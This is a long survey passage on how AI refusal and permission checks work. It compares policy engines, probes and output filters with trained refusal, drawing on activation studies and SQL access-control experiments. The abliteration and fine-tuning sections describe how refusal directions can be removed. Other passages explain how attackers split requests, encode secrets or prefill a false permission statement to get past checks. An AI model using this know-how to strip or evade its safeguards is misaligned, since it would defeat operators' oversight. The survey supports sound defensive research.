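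Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, so they add an argument for texts of limited length. An encrypted copy of a forbidden text is as harmful as the original if the reader can decrypt it. Since any output could be an encrypted forbidden text, a filter that does not know what the user can decrypt must block everything or nothing. In practice the user has to tell the model how to encrypt its answer, so a filter that also reads those instructions has some evidence of what the output might hide. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover filters that consider inputs and outputs together.

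Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail &amp; No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every possible string, a filter that makes no mistakes exists exactly when the policy is *decidable*. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine, for every string, whether the string breaks it. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do harm when run is not. For an undecidable policy, every filter is wrong about infinitely many strings.

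A filter can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely in use. Amer and colleagues show that for any error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. A finite list can cover nearly everything that a model is likely to produce, so the filter can pass the permitted items on the list and block everything else. No general method can construct such filters for an undecidable policy, but they exist, so the theorem sets no minimum average error. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how well actual classifiers perform. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about meaning state a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the expected attacker.

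They also prove that exact enforcement is possible for actions. If the policy names the forbidden actions, and a monitor observes every action and can stop each one, the monitor can block all the forbidden actions and nothing else. A fixed list of secrets is also a decidable policy. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an output filter that compared answers with such a list let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. But if a filter looks only for exact matches, a model could get a secret past it by encoding the secret, as in the encryption argument.

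### What follows for a permission check

Ball and colleagues do not discuss permission checks, so what follows is an inference from their proof. In Theorem 1, harmful text gets past a filter because it is made to look like innocent text. A policy engine that decides from the delegation record does not take the employee's text as input, so disguising that text cannot change the decision.

The theorem still applies trivially to a permission check, because the check runs much faster than the model and treats innocent and disguised prompts alike. If an authorised employee sends the assistant a disguised request for dangerous information, the check will let it through. The check can be exact about refunds only because its rule concerns who may do what. For harmful requests from authorised users, the operator still depends on trained refusal, content checks and output filters.

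The check also has to identify the operation as a refund without relying on the prompt, because a gateway like EmpowerID's, which infers intent from the text, could misclassify a disguised request. The employee can choose the operation in a form, or the software can decide before generation which tools the employee's session will include. Without a refund tool, the model cannot carry out a hidden instruction to issue a refund. A check at the tool call also works, because by then the model has decoded the request and written it out as a refund.

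The facts the engine reads must also be genuine. *SMSR* (2026) proves a related result for agents that store memories between sessions. Under its assumptions, no deterministic filter that judges stored text by content alone can guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts to the filter. The system has to record each memory's source when storing it.

Glukhov and colleagues also recommended access control, in which software treats some users and sources as trusted and others as untrusted. But another of their arguments applies to permission checks as well as content checks. An attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless parts, ask for each in a separate conversation and combine the answers. Similarly, an employee who may refund up to £500 on an order could issue two refunds of £450. A policy engine that considers each refund separately will allow both. The engine can stop the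 second if the company's software also supplies the total already refunded on the order.

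## What model internals show about when refusal is decided

In many models, a refusal is largely settled while the model processes the prompt, before it generates any text. This makes timing a less reliable way to tell a trained refusal from an authorisation step, which also comes before generation. The evidence comes mostly from studies of *activations*, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text.

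### What the first token gives away

Some chat models reason in writing before they answer. Others start the answer right after the prompt, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that these models have to choose between refusing and complying at that point. The first token alone is a good clue to the choice. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for studying dialogue systems, reports that after harmful requests, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave an average probability of 0.95 to "I" as the first token, which is how most of its refusals start. After harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26.

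An operator can use this signal to control when the system refuses. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a method in which developers train the model to begin its refusals with a special token. Software then reads the probability of that token, and the system refuses if it is above a threshold, which the operator can set without retraining the model. The refusal is still trained, but it has the same kind of adjustable threshold as a content check.

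With randomness turned off, the prompt and the weights together fix the whole answer, so it is trivial that they also fix whether the model refuses. The more interesting claim is that a simple measurement of the model's internal state can detect a coming refusal before the first word, and that changing the internal state it measures changes whether the model refuses.

### From one refusal direction to several

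In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single *refusal direction* largely controlled refusal in the chat models they studied. At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). To find the direction, researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model and record this list just before the answer would begin. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, writes the average for the harmful prompts at layer *l* as *μ<sup>l</sup>* and the average for the harmless ones as *v<sup>l</sup>*. The refusal direction is the difference:

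*r<sup>l</sup>* = *μ<sup>l</sup>* − *v<sup>l</sup>*.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and harmful prompts averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). The direction would be (4, 0), because only the first number separates the two groups. A new prompt scores high if its activations lie far along that direction.

Averages can differ for irrelevant reasons, such as prompt length, so Arditi and colleagues also changed the activations directly. The models refused fewer harmful requests when the activations' component along the direction was removed, and refused harmless ones when more of it was added. So the direction affects refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

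Later work has found that refusal involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions with missing details and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few came close to 0. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Removing the direction for safety refusals did show a difference between the kinds. It nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of incomplete or unsupported requests.

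None of the 11 kinds is a refusal for lack of permission. The evidence that refusals form early is therefore about requests like one for a weapon recipe, and it may not apply when a model declines a refund because its context contains "delegation revoked".

### Recognising harm and refusing

A refusal direction could represent "this request is harmful" or "decline this request". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent harmfulness and refusal at different points in the prompt. Chat software adds formatting tokens after the user's message to mark where it ends. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the message with activations at the last formatting token in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

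At the end of the message, the models' internal representations of harmful requests they mistakenly answered still resembled those of other harmful requests, and those of harmless requests they mistakenly refused resembled those of other harmless ones. At the last formatting token, the representations instead grouped by whether the model would refuse the request. When the formatting tokens were removed, Llama 3's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9%. The rates for the other two models fell less, from 100% to 85.3% and from 98% to 81.3%.

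To check that the harmfulness and refusal signals differ, Zhao and colleagues asked models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. For harmless requests, pushing Qwen2's activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If both directions had represented harmfulness, both would have changed the answer.

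This resembles the split between a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point, with an assessment first and a refusal based on it. But both stages belong to the same network, and nothing guarantees that the refusal will follow the assessment. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse) suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal as well.

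### Where in the network refusal sits

If refusal were stored in a separate part of the weights, a developer could perhaps inspect that part on its own. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for such a part by copying selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matched model without that training. They did this with two pairs of models, then tested the hybrids on harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered.

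The largest test used 100 such prompts and one of the pairs. Copying all the MLP weights, which transform each token's activations separately, produced 61 refusals, while copying the attention weights, which carry information between tokens, produced 8. Copying the MLP weights also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts.

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added the blocks one at a time, choosing the most effective first. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. Two of the six are weak evidence because several blocks tied on refusals and the researchers broke the tie by counting other safe answers. In the larger test, layers 8 to 11 alone produced only 13 refusals. Six blocks together produced 64 and all seven produced 61, so adding a block of safety-trained weights can reduce refusal. Refusal is therefore more concentrated in some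 parts of these networks than in others, but no block works as a self-contained module.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found that harmful prompts in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B aligned more closely with the refusal direction at each successive layer, which fits a refusal decision that starts early. But when the researchers suppressed some of the internal features behind refusal, other features that had been inactive became active and took over their role. An auditor who listed only the features active during a normal refusal would miss these backups.

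### Refusals that form during generation

Not every study supports an early decision. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traced 17 refusals through the 28 blocks of layers in Qwen2.5 7B, and "sorry" became the leading prediction only at block 22 or 23. This is the timing of a particular word, however, and according to the paper it doesn't locate a causal decision point.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Adding the signal for harmfulness at layer 10 in a single pass had an effect on refusal words that faded within about two layers and was gone at the output. Adding it again at every step of generation recovered refusal at a rate of 0.65. Recognising harm early is apparently not enough to make this model refuse, and the signal has to persist while the model writes.

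Reasoning models are the clearest counterexample, and they matter more as developers release more of them. Such a model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so it can decide to refuse several paragraphs after the prompt and still refuse from the first word of the answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four open reasoning models on 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain, then scored each answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance.

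They then compared how much the scores varied with and without a fixed chain. Suppose that one chain always leads to a score of 0 and another always to 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the prompt's scores but zero within each chain, so the chain accounts for all of the variation. Fixing the chain substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003. Other prompts led to a refusal every time. The models may have settled on those refusals before they began reasoning, or their reasoning may always have reached the same conclusion.

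The researchers also looked at prompts for which the chain of thought clearly affected whether the model refused. In a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For a request about identity theft, an opening that described someone asking the question led to refusal in all 15 continuations. A similar opening, in which the model began working out the answer, led to an average compliance score of 0.98. GPT-OSS-20B moved towards its decision more gradually.

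For these requests, a check in front of the model acts earlier than the trained refusal. But timing is a poor way to identify the check, because switching off the chain of thought moves the refusal back to the first token without adding any component.

### Asking models to predict their own refusals

If the prompt largely settles a refusal, a model might be able to predict it. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. There were 300 base requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels of harm from plainly safe to plainly harmful. With paraphrases, this came to 900 trials per model. (Gondil gives the total as 3,754, although four sets of 900 make 3,600.)

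| Model | Correct predictions, all requests | Correct where the model usually, but not always, refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 66.7% |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because the level of harm predicts most of the outcome. Models refused 0.3% of requests at level 3 and 57% at level 4. If they answered everything at levels 1 and 2 and refused everything at level 5, then simply predicting refusal at levels 4 and 5 would have been right about 93% of the time. A model can therefore do well by recognising harmful requests, without any special access to its own workings. A stronger test would also ask each model to predict the other three models' refusals, to see whether it predicts its own better.

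The scores also depend on what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.2 often declines part of a request and helps with the rest. When Gondil counted only complete refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%.

The study shows that many refusals can be predicted from the request, as we would expect if models decide early whether to refuse. This doesn't help distinguish a trained refusal from an outside check, because anyone who has a policy engine's rule and inputs can predict its decisions even more reliably.

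### Probes as a borderline case

A probe makes it harder to tell an authorisation step from refusal training. It is a separate program that its developer can train, replace or switch off, but its only input is the main model's activations. Anthropic combines probes with other classifiers in production. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof-of-concept probe for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a six-layer network with 13.9 million parameters. The probe reads the final layer's activations just before the model generates its first token, and classifies each prompt as harmful or benign and as direct or adversarially disguised.

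The researchers compared the probe with Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter guard model. With the probe in place, harmful responses fell by more than half, and almost all direct, benign requests got through. The probe was more likely to block benign requests that were phrased like attacks. The comparison favours the probe in two ways. First, the researchers trained it on the same collection of prompts that supplied most of the test, although they also tested it on 400 harmful requests from a different benchmark. Second, the probe's small size does not reflect the computation the main model needs to read each prompt before the probe can judge it. EmpowerID says its gateway keeps denied requests away from the model, but a probe cannot do this because the model has to read the prompt first.

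Zhao and colleagues built a simpler detector, Latent Guard, that checks whether a request's activations are closer to the average for 100 harmful examples or the average for 100 harmless ones. Their results help show how a probe would do on the five tests of a difference in kind.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed, so Latent Guard would still have flagged those requests. The probe therefore passes the version of the test that changes the weights, which trained refusal fails. However, the fine-tuning was narrow and did not aim to deceive the detector, and someone who trained the model to hide the signal might well succeed. A probe built for one model also will not generally work on a different one.

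Changing the rule is about as easy with a probe as with any other content check. An operator can move the probe's threshold immediately. Adding a new category of forbidden request would usually require new labelled examples and a retrained probe, though the main model could stay as it is.

When a test changes the permission but not the words, a probe fails if the delegation record is missing from the context, as does any check that sees only the words. Neither group tested whether a probe could read the permission when the record is included.

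Tests that change a request's wording but not whether it is permitted give mixed results. Among persuasively reworded requests that had got past Qwen2, Latent Guard recognised 75% as harmful and Llama Guard 3 recognised 17.8%. When attackers had instead placed the request inside a jailbreak template, Latent Guard recognised 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 recognised 91.4%. Latent Guard still depends on wording because wording affects the activations it probes.

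Removing the authorisation probe from Llama 3.1 would allow more harmful answers on Saglam and colleagues' benchmarks, so the probe prevents some harmful answers there that trained refusal does not.

Based on these results, a probe counts as an authorisation step because it runs before generation, but the evidence it uses makes it a content check. It can be independent of the model's tendency to refuse, but it still depends on what the model represents.

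### Refusal after the weights change

Changing a model's weights can weaken or remove trained refusal. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) cites several studies in which further training did this. *Abliteration* needs no further training and instead edits the weights to remove the refusal direction. It is less effective on reasoning models. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the direction from the activations of their four models, compliance with harmful requests rose less reliably than in earlier chat models, and scores on ordinary reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30%.

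Developers who publish weights have therefore looked for ways to make refusal harder to remove. Truong disguises the refusal direction by rewriting some of the weights so that harmful prompts produce random signals in its place. He then adjusts later layers to respond to those signals as before. On his scale, where higher scores mean more refusal, Llama 3 8B originally scored 10.0. After abliteration, it scored 5.7 without the defence and 7.8 with it. For Gemma 2 9B, the defence raised the score after abliteration from −16.0 to −1.3, still far below the original 7.1, and cut the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 56.2% to 33.6%. The defence also does not help if the unprotected weights are already public, because an attacker can edit those instead.

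Other researchers try to preserve refusal during fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tests its method by fine-tuning models on just ten harmful examples, and also reports a loss of usefulness. Gemma 2 9B scored 60.4% on the same kind of mathematics problem with this method and 70.5% with a standard one. *INSEP* (2026) returns to abliteration and tries to make the refusal direction inseparable from the rest of the model.

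Such defences have a poor record once attackers adapt to them. According to *Fool's Gold* (2026), adaptive fine-tuning that preserves a model's abilities defeats tamper-resistant training as a class. It adds that one defence, which trains a model against simulated abliteration, had an escape rate of 0.49 to 0.68 even in that defence's own evaluation. *A Few Steps Further* describes repeat tests of two other defences, in which changing the random seed, a training setting or the dataset was enough to overturn the original conclusions. Attackers also choose how long to train, so a defence that survives a short attack may fail under a longer one. *TamperBench* (2026) tests more systematically, covering 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters, five of them with added defences, and extending to models with 32 and 70 billion. It considers both how often each model refuses and how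 useful it remains, since an attacker gains little from a model that the attack has ruined.

None of this affects a policy engine or a separate guard model while the provider runs the main model on its own servers. A customer who fine-tunes the model there may weaken the trained refusals, but the provider's check will still screen every request. More durable refusals are most valuable when the weights are public, because whoever runs the model can leave out both the check and the probe.

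## Experiments that give the same rule to a prompt, a separate checker and fine-tuning

A fair comparison between an authorisation step and refusal training requires both to enforce the same rule on the same requests. This is difficult with ordinary safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful content, whereas a permission check decides who may do what. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this by using database permissions. It tests how models enforce one set of access rules from a prompt, through a second model that checks the first one's work, and after fine-tuning.

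### Four roles and three designs

The models had to turn a question in plain English into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The researchers took two public collections of such questions, Spider and BIRD, and gave each database four roles:

- Role 1 may read everything, like an administrator.
- Role 2 may read only some of the tables, like a member of one department.
- Role 3 may read every table but only selected columns, so salaries or identifiers can stay hidden.
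- Role 4 may read a few non-sensitive tables and some aggregated figures, like an outside user.

The same question can therefore be allowed from one role and forbidden from another, as with the two refund requests. The 50% bound applies to a system that receives only the question, so it doesn't limit these three designs, which also receive the user's permissions.

Ordinary software worked out the correct decisions by comparing the tables and columns a question needs with those the role may read. Let *T*<sub>u</sub> be the tables open to user *u*, and *C*<sub>u</sub>(*t*) the columns open to that user in table *t*. A query *y* complies if

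tab(*y*) ⊆ *T*<sub>u</sub> and col(*y*, *t*) ⊆ *C*<sub>u</sub>(*t*) for every table *t* in tab(*y*),

where tab(*y*) and col(*y*, *t*) are the tables and columns that the query uses. If a role may read the table of students but not its e-mail column, the correct response to a question about students' e-mail addresses is a denial. This gave the researchers about 19,600 labelled queries for Spider and 35,800 for BIRD.

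In the prompt design, which works much like a system-prompt policy, one model receives the question, the database structure and the policy, and either writes a query or refuses. In the checker design, one model writes the query without seeing the policy, and a second model compares the finished query with the policy and allows or denies it. For the fine-tuning design, the researchers trained models on Spider examples, about half of them forbidden, to write the query or reply "Access Denied". A fine-tuned model still receives the policy with every question. Training therefore taught it to apply written policies in general, so an administrator could change a user's permissions without retraining it.

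The main measure is *refusal F1*, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of forbidden requests that the system refuses, and it falls with every false permit. Precision is the share of refusals that are correct, and it falls with every false denial. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

With the checker, Mistral 7B had a precision of 0.909 and a recall of 0.842 on Spider, which gives an F1 of 0.874.

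### Fine-tuning won at home and the checker won away

The table gives refusal F1 for the two models that the researchers fine-tuned. The prompt and checker figures are for prompts without worked examples.

| | Prompt | Separate checker | Fine-tuning on Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral 7B, Spider** | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, Spider** | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.878 |
| **Mistral 7B, BIRD** | 0.552 | 0.816 | 0.663 |
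| **Llama 3.1 8B, BIRD** | 0.633 | 0.839 | 0.646 |

On Spider, fine-tuning performed best, although for Llama it beat the checker by less than 0.01. Klisura and colleagues tested each model only on questions and combinations of database and role that were not in its training data. That data could still have included the same database with a different role, which probably helped.

The training did not use BIRD, which has more complicated databases and policies. On this benchmark, the checker held up much better, and fine-tuned Llama did hardly better than Llama with a prompt alone.

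Refusal F1 can make a poor system look respectable. If half the test requests are forbidden, a system that refuses everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.667. Fine-tuned Mistral scored slightly less than that on BIRD. The researchers don't give the balance of their test sets, but if it was even, precision and recall imply the following errors for Mistral on BIRD, per 100 forbidden and 100 legitimate requests:

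| | False permits | False denials |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt** | 39 | 61 |
| **Separate checker** | 13 | 26 |
| **Fine-tuning on Spider** | 19 | 63 |

So fine-tuning did carry over to BIRD in one respect, since it halved the false permits. It did nothing for the false denials.

Fine-tuning also had an advantage that refusal F1 doesn't measure. When the system rightly allowed a request, fine-tuned Mistral wrote a query that returned the correct result 76% of the time on Spider and 34% on BIRD, compared with 23% and 10% for Mistral with the checker. The training examples included correct queries, so this improvement comes from learning to write SQL and has little to do with authorisation. A company would presumably want the fine-tuned model with a checker behind it. Klisura and colleagues recommend hybrid systems but don't report that combination, so their results don't show how much a checker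 would add to a model that has already learned to refuse.

### A separate checker or a better one

The checker used for those figures was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For Mistral and Llama, moving from prompt to checker therefore both separated the decision from the writing and gave the decision to a different model. The researchers also tried other checkers, so readers can compare each model's F1 when it decides and writes in one step with its F1 when it checks its own finished query.

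| | Spider, one step | Spider, checks itself | BIRD, one step | BIRD, checks itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.701 | 0.852 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (14B version)** | 0.832 | 0.849 | 0.757 | 0.850 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0.713 | 0.656 | 0.633 | 0.671 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 0.599 | 0.661 | 0.552 | 0.654 |

Separation helped the two stronger models, especially on BIRD. Mistral's apparent gain is misleading because most of its improvement to 0.874 in the main comparison came from bringing in GPT-4o-mini. When Mistral checked its own Spider queries, it had a recall of 0.959 and a precision of 0.504, so on a balanced test it would have blocked about 94 of every 100 legitimate requests.

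A separate step helps a capable model, plausibly because a finished query names the tables and columns it uses, so the checker only has to compare them with the user's permissions. A model that decides from the question must first work out which data the answer requires, and it may start writing the query before it has done so. In one example, a user who was allowed to see the names of employees and departments, but not salaries, asked for average salaries. The single-step model wrote the query anyway, while the checker found the salary column in the query and denied it.

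Better prompting closed part of the gap. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's single-step score rose to 0.832 on Spider and 0.780 on BIRD. The same kind of examples lowered the two-step score to 0.775 and 0.720. The best two-step variant, which uses the checker, still scored higher than the best single-step variant, by 0.045 on Spider and 0.072 on BIRD. Reasoning mattered at least as much on Spider, where the best single-step score fell by 0.089 and the best two-step score by 0.079 when the models had to decide without reasoning in writing first.

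Klisura and colleagues also tested the two-step design outside databases, on workplace requests that a model must grant in full, grant in part or reject. GPT-4o-mini's average F1 over the three outcomes rose from 0.288 to 0.379 on easy cases and from 0.195 to 0.253 on hard ones. The design improved scores, as it did on databases, but both versions still scored too low for any company to rely on.

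### Longer policies and other limits

All three designs scored lower on longer policies. The researchers sorted the BIRD policies into short, medium and long groups, which averaged about 2,700, 8,000 and 22,700 characters. From short to long, GPT-4o-mini with a prompt and worked examples fell from 0.809 to 0.630, the GPT-4o-mini checker from 0.904 to 0.690, and fine-tuned Mistral from 0.769 to 0.548. Training inputs were cut off at 4,096 tokens, and a long policy probably exceeds that by itself, so Mistral was tested on longer policies than any it had trained on.

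Some of the published figures on policy length are inconsistent. For fine-tuned Mistral on long policies, the stated precision and recall of 0.450 and 0.475 would give an F1 of 0.462. For the checker on long policies, the stated false-permit rate is 33%, but a recall of 0.974 implies less than 3%. The general decline is believable because it appears in every design, but it is unclear from the figures whether the checker failed on long policies by permitting too much or blocking too much.

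The checker also acts after the model has written the query and before the database runs it, so it isn't strictly an authorisation step before generation. A check before the model would have only the question and would have to work out which columns the answer needs, a harder task that the single-step models did badly. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) provides a benchmark for such a check, in which models judge a user's request against an organisation's list of policies, and reports that the task is challenging.

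In practice, nobody needs a language model for this check. The policies are the statements that database software uses to grant access, so the database can enforce them itself when the query arrives. SQL is useful as a testbed because software can determine with certainty whether each decision was right.

The models are small and old by now, and a current one might apply a 22,700-character policy without trouble. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the closest newer experiment, doesn't settle this because it also uses small models, of seven and eight billion parameters. It compares permission rules in the system prompt with a trained adjustment to the model's activations. The adjustment cut leaks of restricted medical-system data to between 0% and 2.5%, but the experiment isn't a replication because it doesn't test a separate checker.

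### Training the model to write its decision first

*Chain-of-Authorization* goes further than Klisura and colleagues in building the decision into the model. Software writes the user's permission labels into the system prompt and attaches labels to the documents and tools available to the model. Before answering or refusing, the model writes which permission the request needs, which permissions the user has, and whether they match. In the training examples, a user with the right label gets an answer, while a user with the wrong label or only a public one gets a refusal. The model's refusals are therefore trained refusals, although they look like the output of a check.

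The researchers trained Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in this way on five datasets, including exam questions labelled by subject, questions about particular documents, and commands to a phone. The trained models refused nearly all unauthorised requests. For authorised users, the models' accuracy ranged from slightly above to about ten points below that of models fine-tuned without permissions.

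They also resisted attacks well. On questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, attackers with the wrong label succeeded at most 0.27% of the time, even with persuasive rewording and automated jailbreaks. Visitors with only a public label got answers from the smallest model more often, 6.5% of the time with no attack and 9.1% when they asked for an unusual style of answer.

These rates count any answer containing "Sorry" as a refusal, which is a crude test because a model can apologise and then comply. Klisura and colleagues saw small models such as Mistral 7B write "Access Denied" and then continue with all or part of the forbidden query. A separate enforcement point that detected the denial and discarded the rest would prevent this.

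To test whether the written decision controls the answer, the researchers inserted a false statement that an authorised user's permissions did not match. Refusals rose from 0% to 100%. *Chain-of-Authorization* presents this as evidence that the model reasons about authorisation. But a false statement that the permissions do match might work just as well for an attacker, and the researchers don't report testing this. Anyone who can write the opening of the model's answer, including anyone running an open-weight model, could try it.

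Plots of the trained model's activations are consistent with the refusal forming during generation. Activations for matching and mismatched permissions overlapped at the end of the prompt and separated only after the model had written its decision. However, Sun and colleagues studied models without permission training and found that activations at the end of the prompt differed clearly between users with different permissions. Together, the plots suggest that a model represents the permissions granted in the prompt early, but computes later whether they cover the request. Two-dimensional plots can miss differences in the activations, so a trained probe would be a better test.

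#### Permissions that the model has never seen

Because the user's labels are in the system prompt, a company can revoke a permission without retraining the model. Adding a new kind of permission is harder, because the method adds every label to the model's vocabulary as a new token, and the model learns what to do with that token during training. A label created later would have no trained token, and *Chain-of-Authorization* reports no test on labels absent from training. One dataset has 1,234 labels and only 1,252 training questions, so the model can't have had much practice with each label and may have learned to compare labels in general, but it had still seen those labels in training. Klisura and colleagues came closer to testing unfamiliar permissions when they evaluated their fine-tuned models on BIRD, where F1 fell by more than 0.2.

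Writing a policy as ordinary text avoids the problem of untrained tokens, because the model can read a new rule even if it applies the rule badly.

#### The gateway in the comparison

*Chain-of-Authorization* also tested a real authorisation step ahead of generation. A small text classifier based on RoBERTa (2019) predicted which permission each question needed, and the system then either let the main model answer or blocked it. With three labels, authorised users' accuracy fell by between 0.6 and 2.5 points. With 57 exam subjects as labels, it fell by more than 13 points on all three models, compared with 3 to 10 points for the trained models. The classifier presumably assigned some legitimate questions to the wrong subject.

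The researchers report that this external module refused far less often on questions about documents. But in that test they replaced the classifier with manual filtering, which gave an unauthorised user's model either no document or four documents from other areas. The filtering withheld information but did not tell the model to refuse, so the low refusal rate is not evidence against gateways. The documents and users also had explicit labels, which a few lines of ordinary software could have compared.

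*AUDITPLAN* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the model first commits to a short structured plan with one field for the threat and another for the action, such as "refuse". During training, simple software rules check the answer against the plan. The paper calls these rules heuristics that guarantee nothing about meaning. Because the plan is structured, outside software could easily read it and enforce the model's decision to refuse by stopping the answer.

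### How reliably models follow a system prompt

Most companies write their rules into the system prompt rather than fine-tuning a model or building a checker. Recent measurements suggest that current models follow one simple rule well but several at once much less well.

*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a model as the chatbot for each of 30 invented companies, with an average of 29 rules in its system prompt. The researchers wrote 900 requests that each touched at least two rules. For instance, a customer with diabetes asks about lunch options, and the chatbot is allowed to describe products but not to give personal medical advice. The correct response describes the products and leaves out the advice.

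Nine models mishandled 33.1% of these requests on average, with rates from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. For five of the models, the researchers also split each request into questions that each involved only one rule, and error rates fell to between 2.4% and 4.2%. Length doesn't explain the gap, because the longest combined requests caused hardly more errors than the shortest.

The researchers chose difficult requests, so 33.1% is not an estimate for everyday use. When they generated requests without targeting specific weaknesses, two models failed on only 4% to 11%. But combined rules are common in practice. Of 1,000 real exchanges with deployed chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one policy, and errors were about three times as frequent in those as in the rest.

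About 60% of the test requests called for a partial answer, and an authorisation step that can only allow or deny a whole request handles these poorly. Denying the diabetic customer's question would be a false denial, but if the step allows it, the operator still relies on the model to leave out the medical advice. An outside check is much better suited to rules that require some condition to be met before the chatbot may give out information. Models mishandled 55% of the requests designed to make them give the information too early, though this figure includes other mistakes, such as withholding too much. Software could prevent early disclosure by keeping the information out of the context until the customer has met the condition.

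Liu and colleagues also put 30 such requests to each of three city chatbots, in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the 90 answers wrong. They built the tests from public policy documents and can't tell how each city's system applies its rules, so this result may not be about system prompts.

Adversarial wording is a separate problem. *Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 5,920 requests in eight industries. The models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly, but refused only 13% to 40% of adversarial requests that the organisation's policy prohibited, a false-permit rate of at least 60%. The models given the system prompt often failed to enforce prohibitions when users pushed against them, but were not too strict or too lenient in general.

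The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because language models did much of the marking. When checked against human judgments, the automatic judge that Liu and colleagues used missed 30% of the errors and raised few false alarms, so the true error rates may be higher. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, measured how well models comply with published rulebooks and had three models judge the same answers. A single model's compliance score varied by up to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the judge, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. A buyer can therefore trust a comparison of how well two models follow policies more than either model's error rate.

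### Software that fetches the rules before each call

A system prompt can go out of date, and a long one makes the model search for the relevant rule. Some systems deal with both problems with *middleware*, software that runs between the application and the model. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes middleware that contacts a rule server before every call to the model. It sends the agent's identity, the task and current conditions, such as a supplier disruption. The server returns the rules that apply, and the middleware puts them at the start of the system prompt. The model must then write out its reasoning and choose to proceed, correct its plan or refer the action to a person.

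This middleware runs before generation and can use facts that are not in the user's message. An administrator can change a rule on the server, and the change applies from the next call. If the model follows the rules, the middleware would do well on both the test that changes the rule and the test that changes the permission but not the words. But it does not block actions, because it only selects the rules given to the model and leaves the model to determine whether an action complies. It is therefore not an authorisation step, though it is an efficient way to maintain a system-prompt policy.

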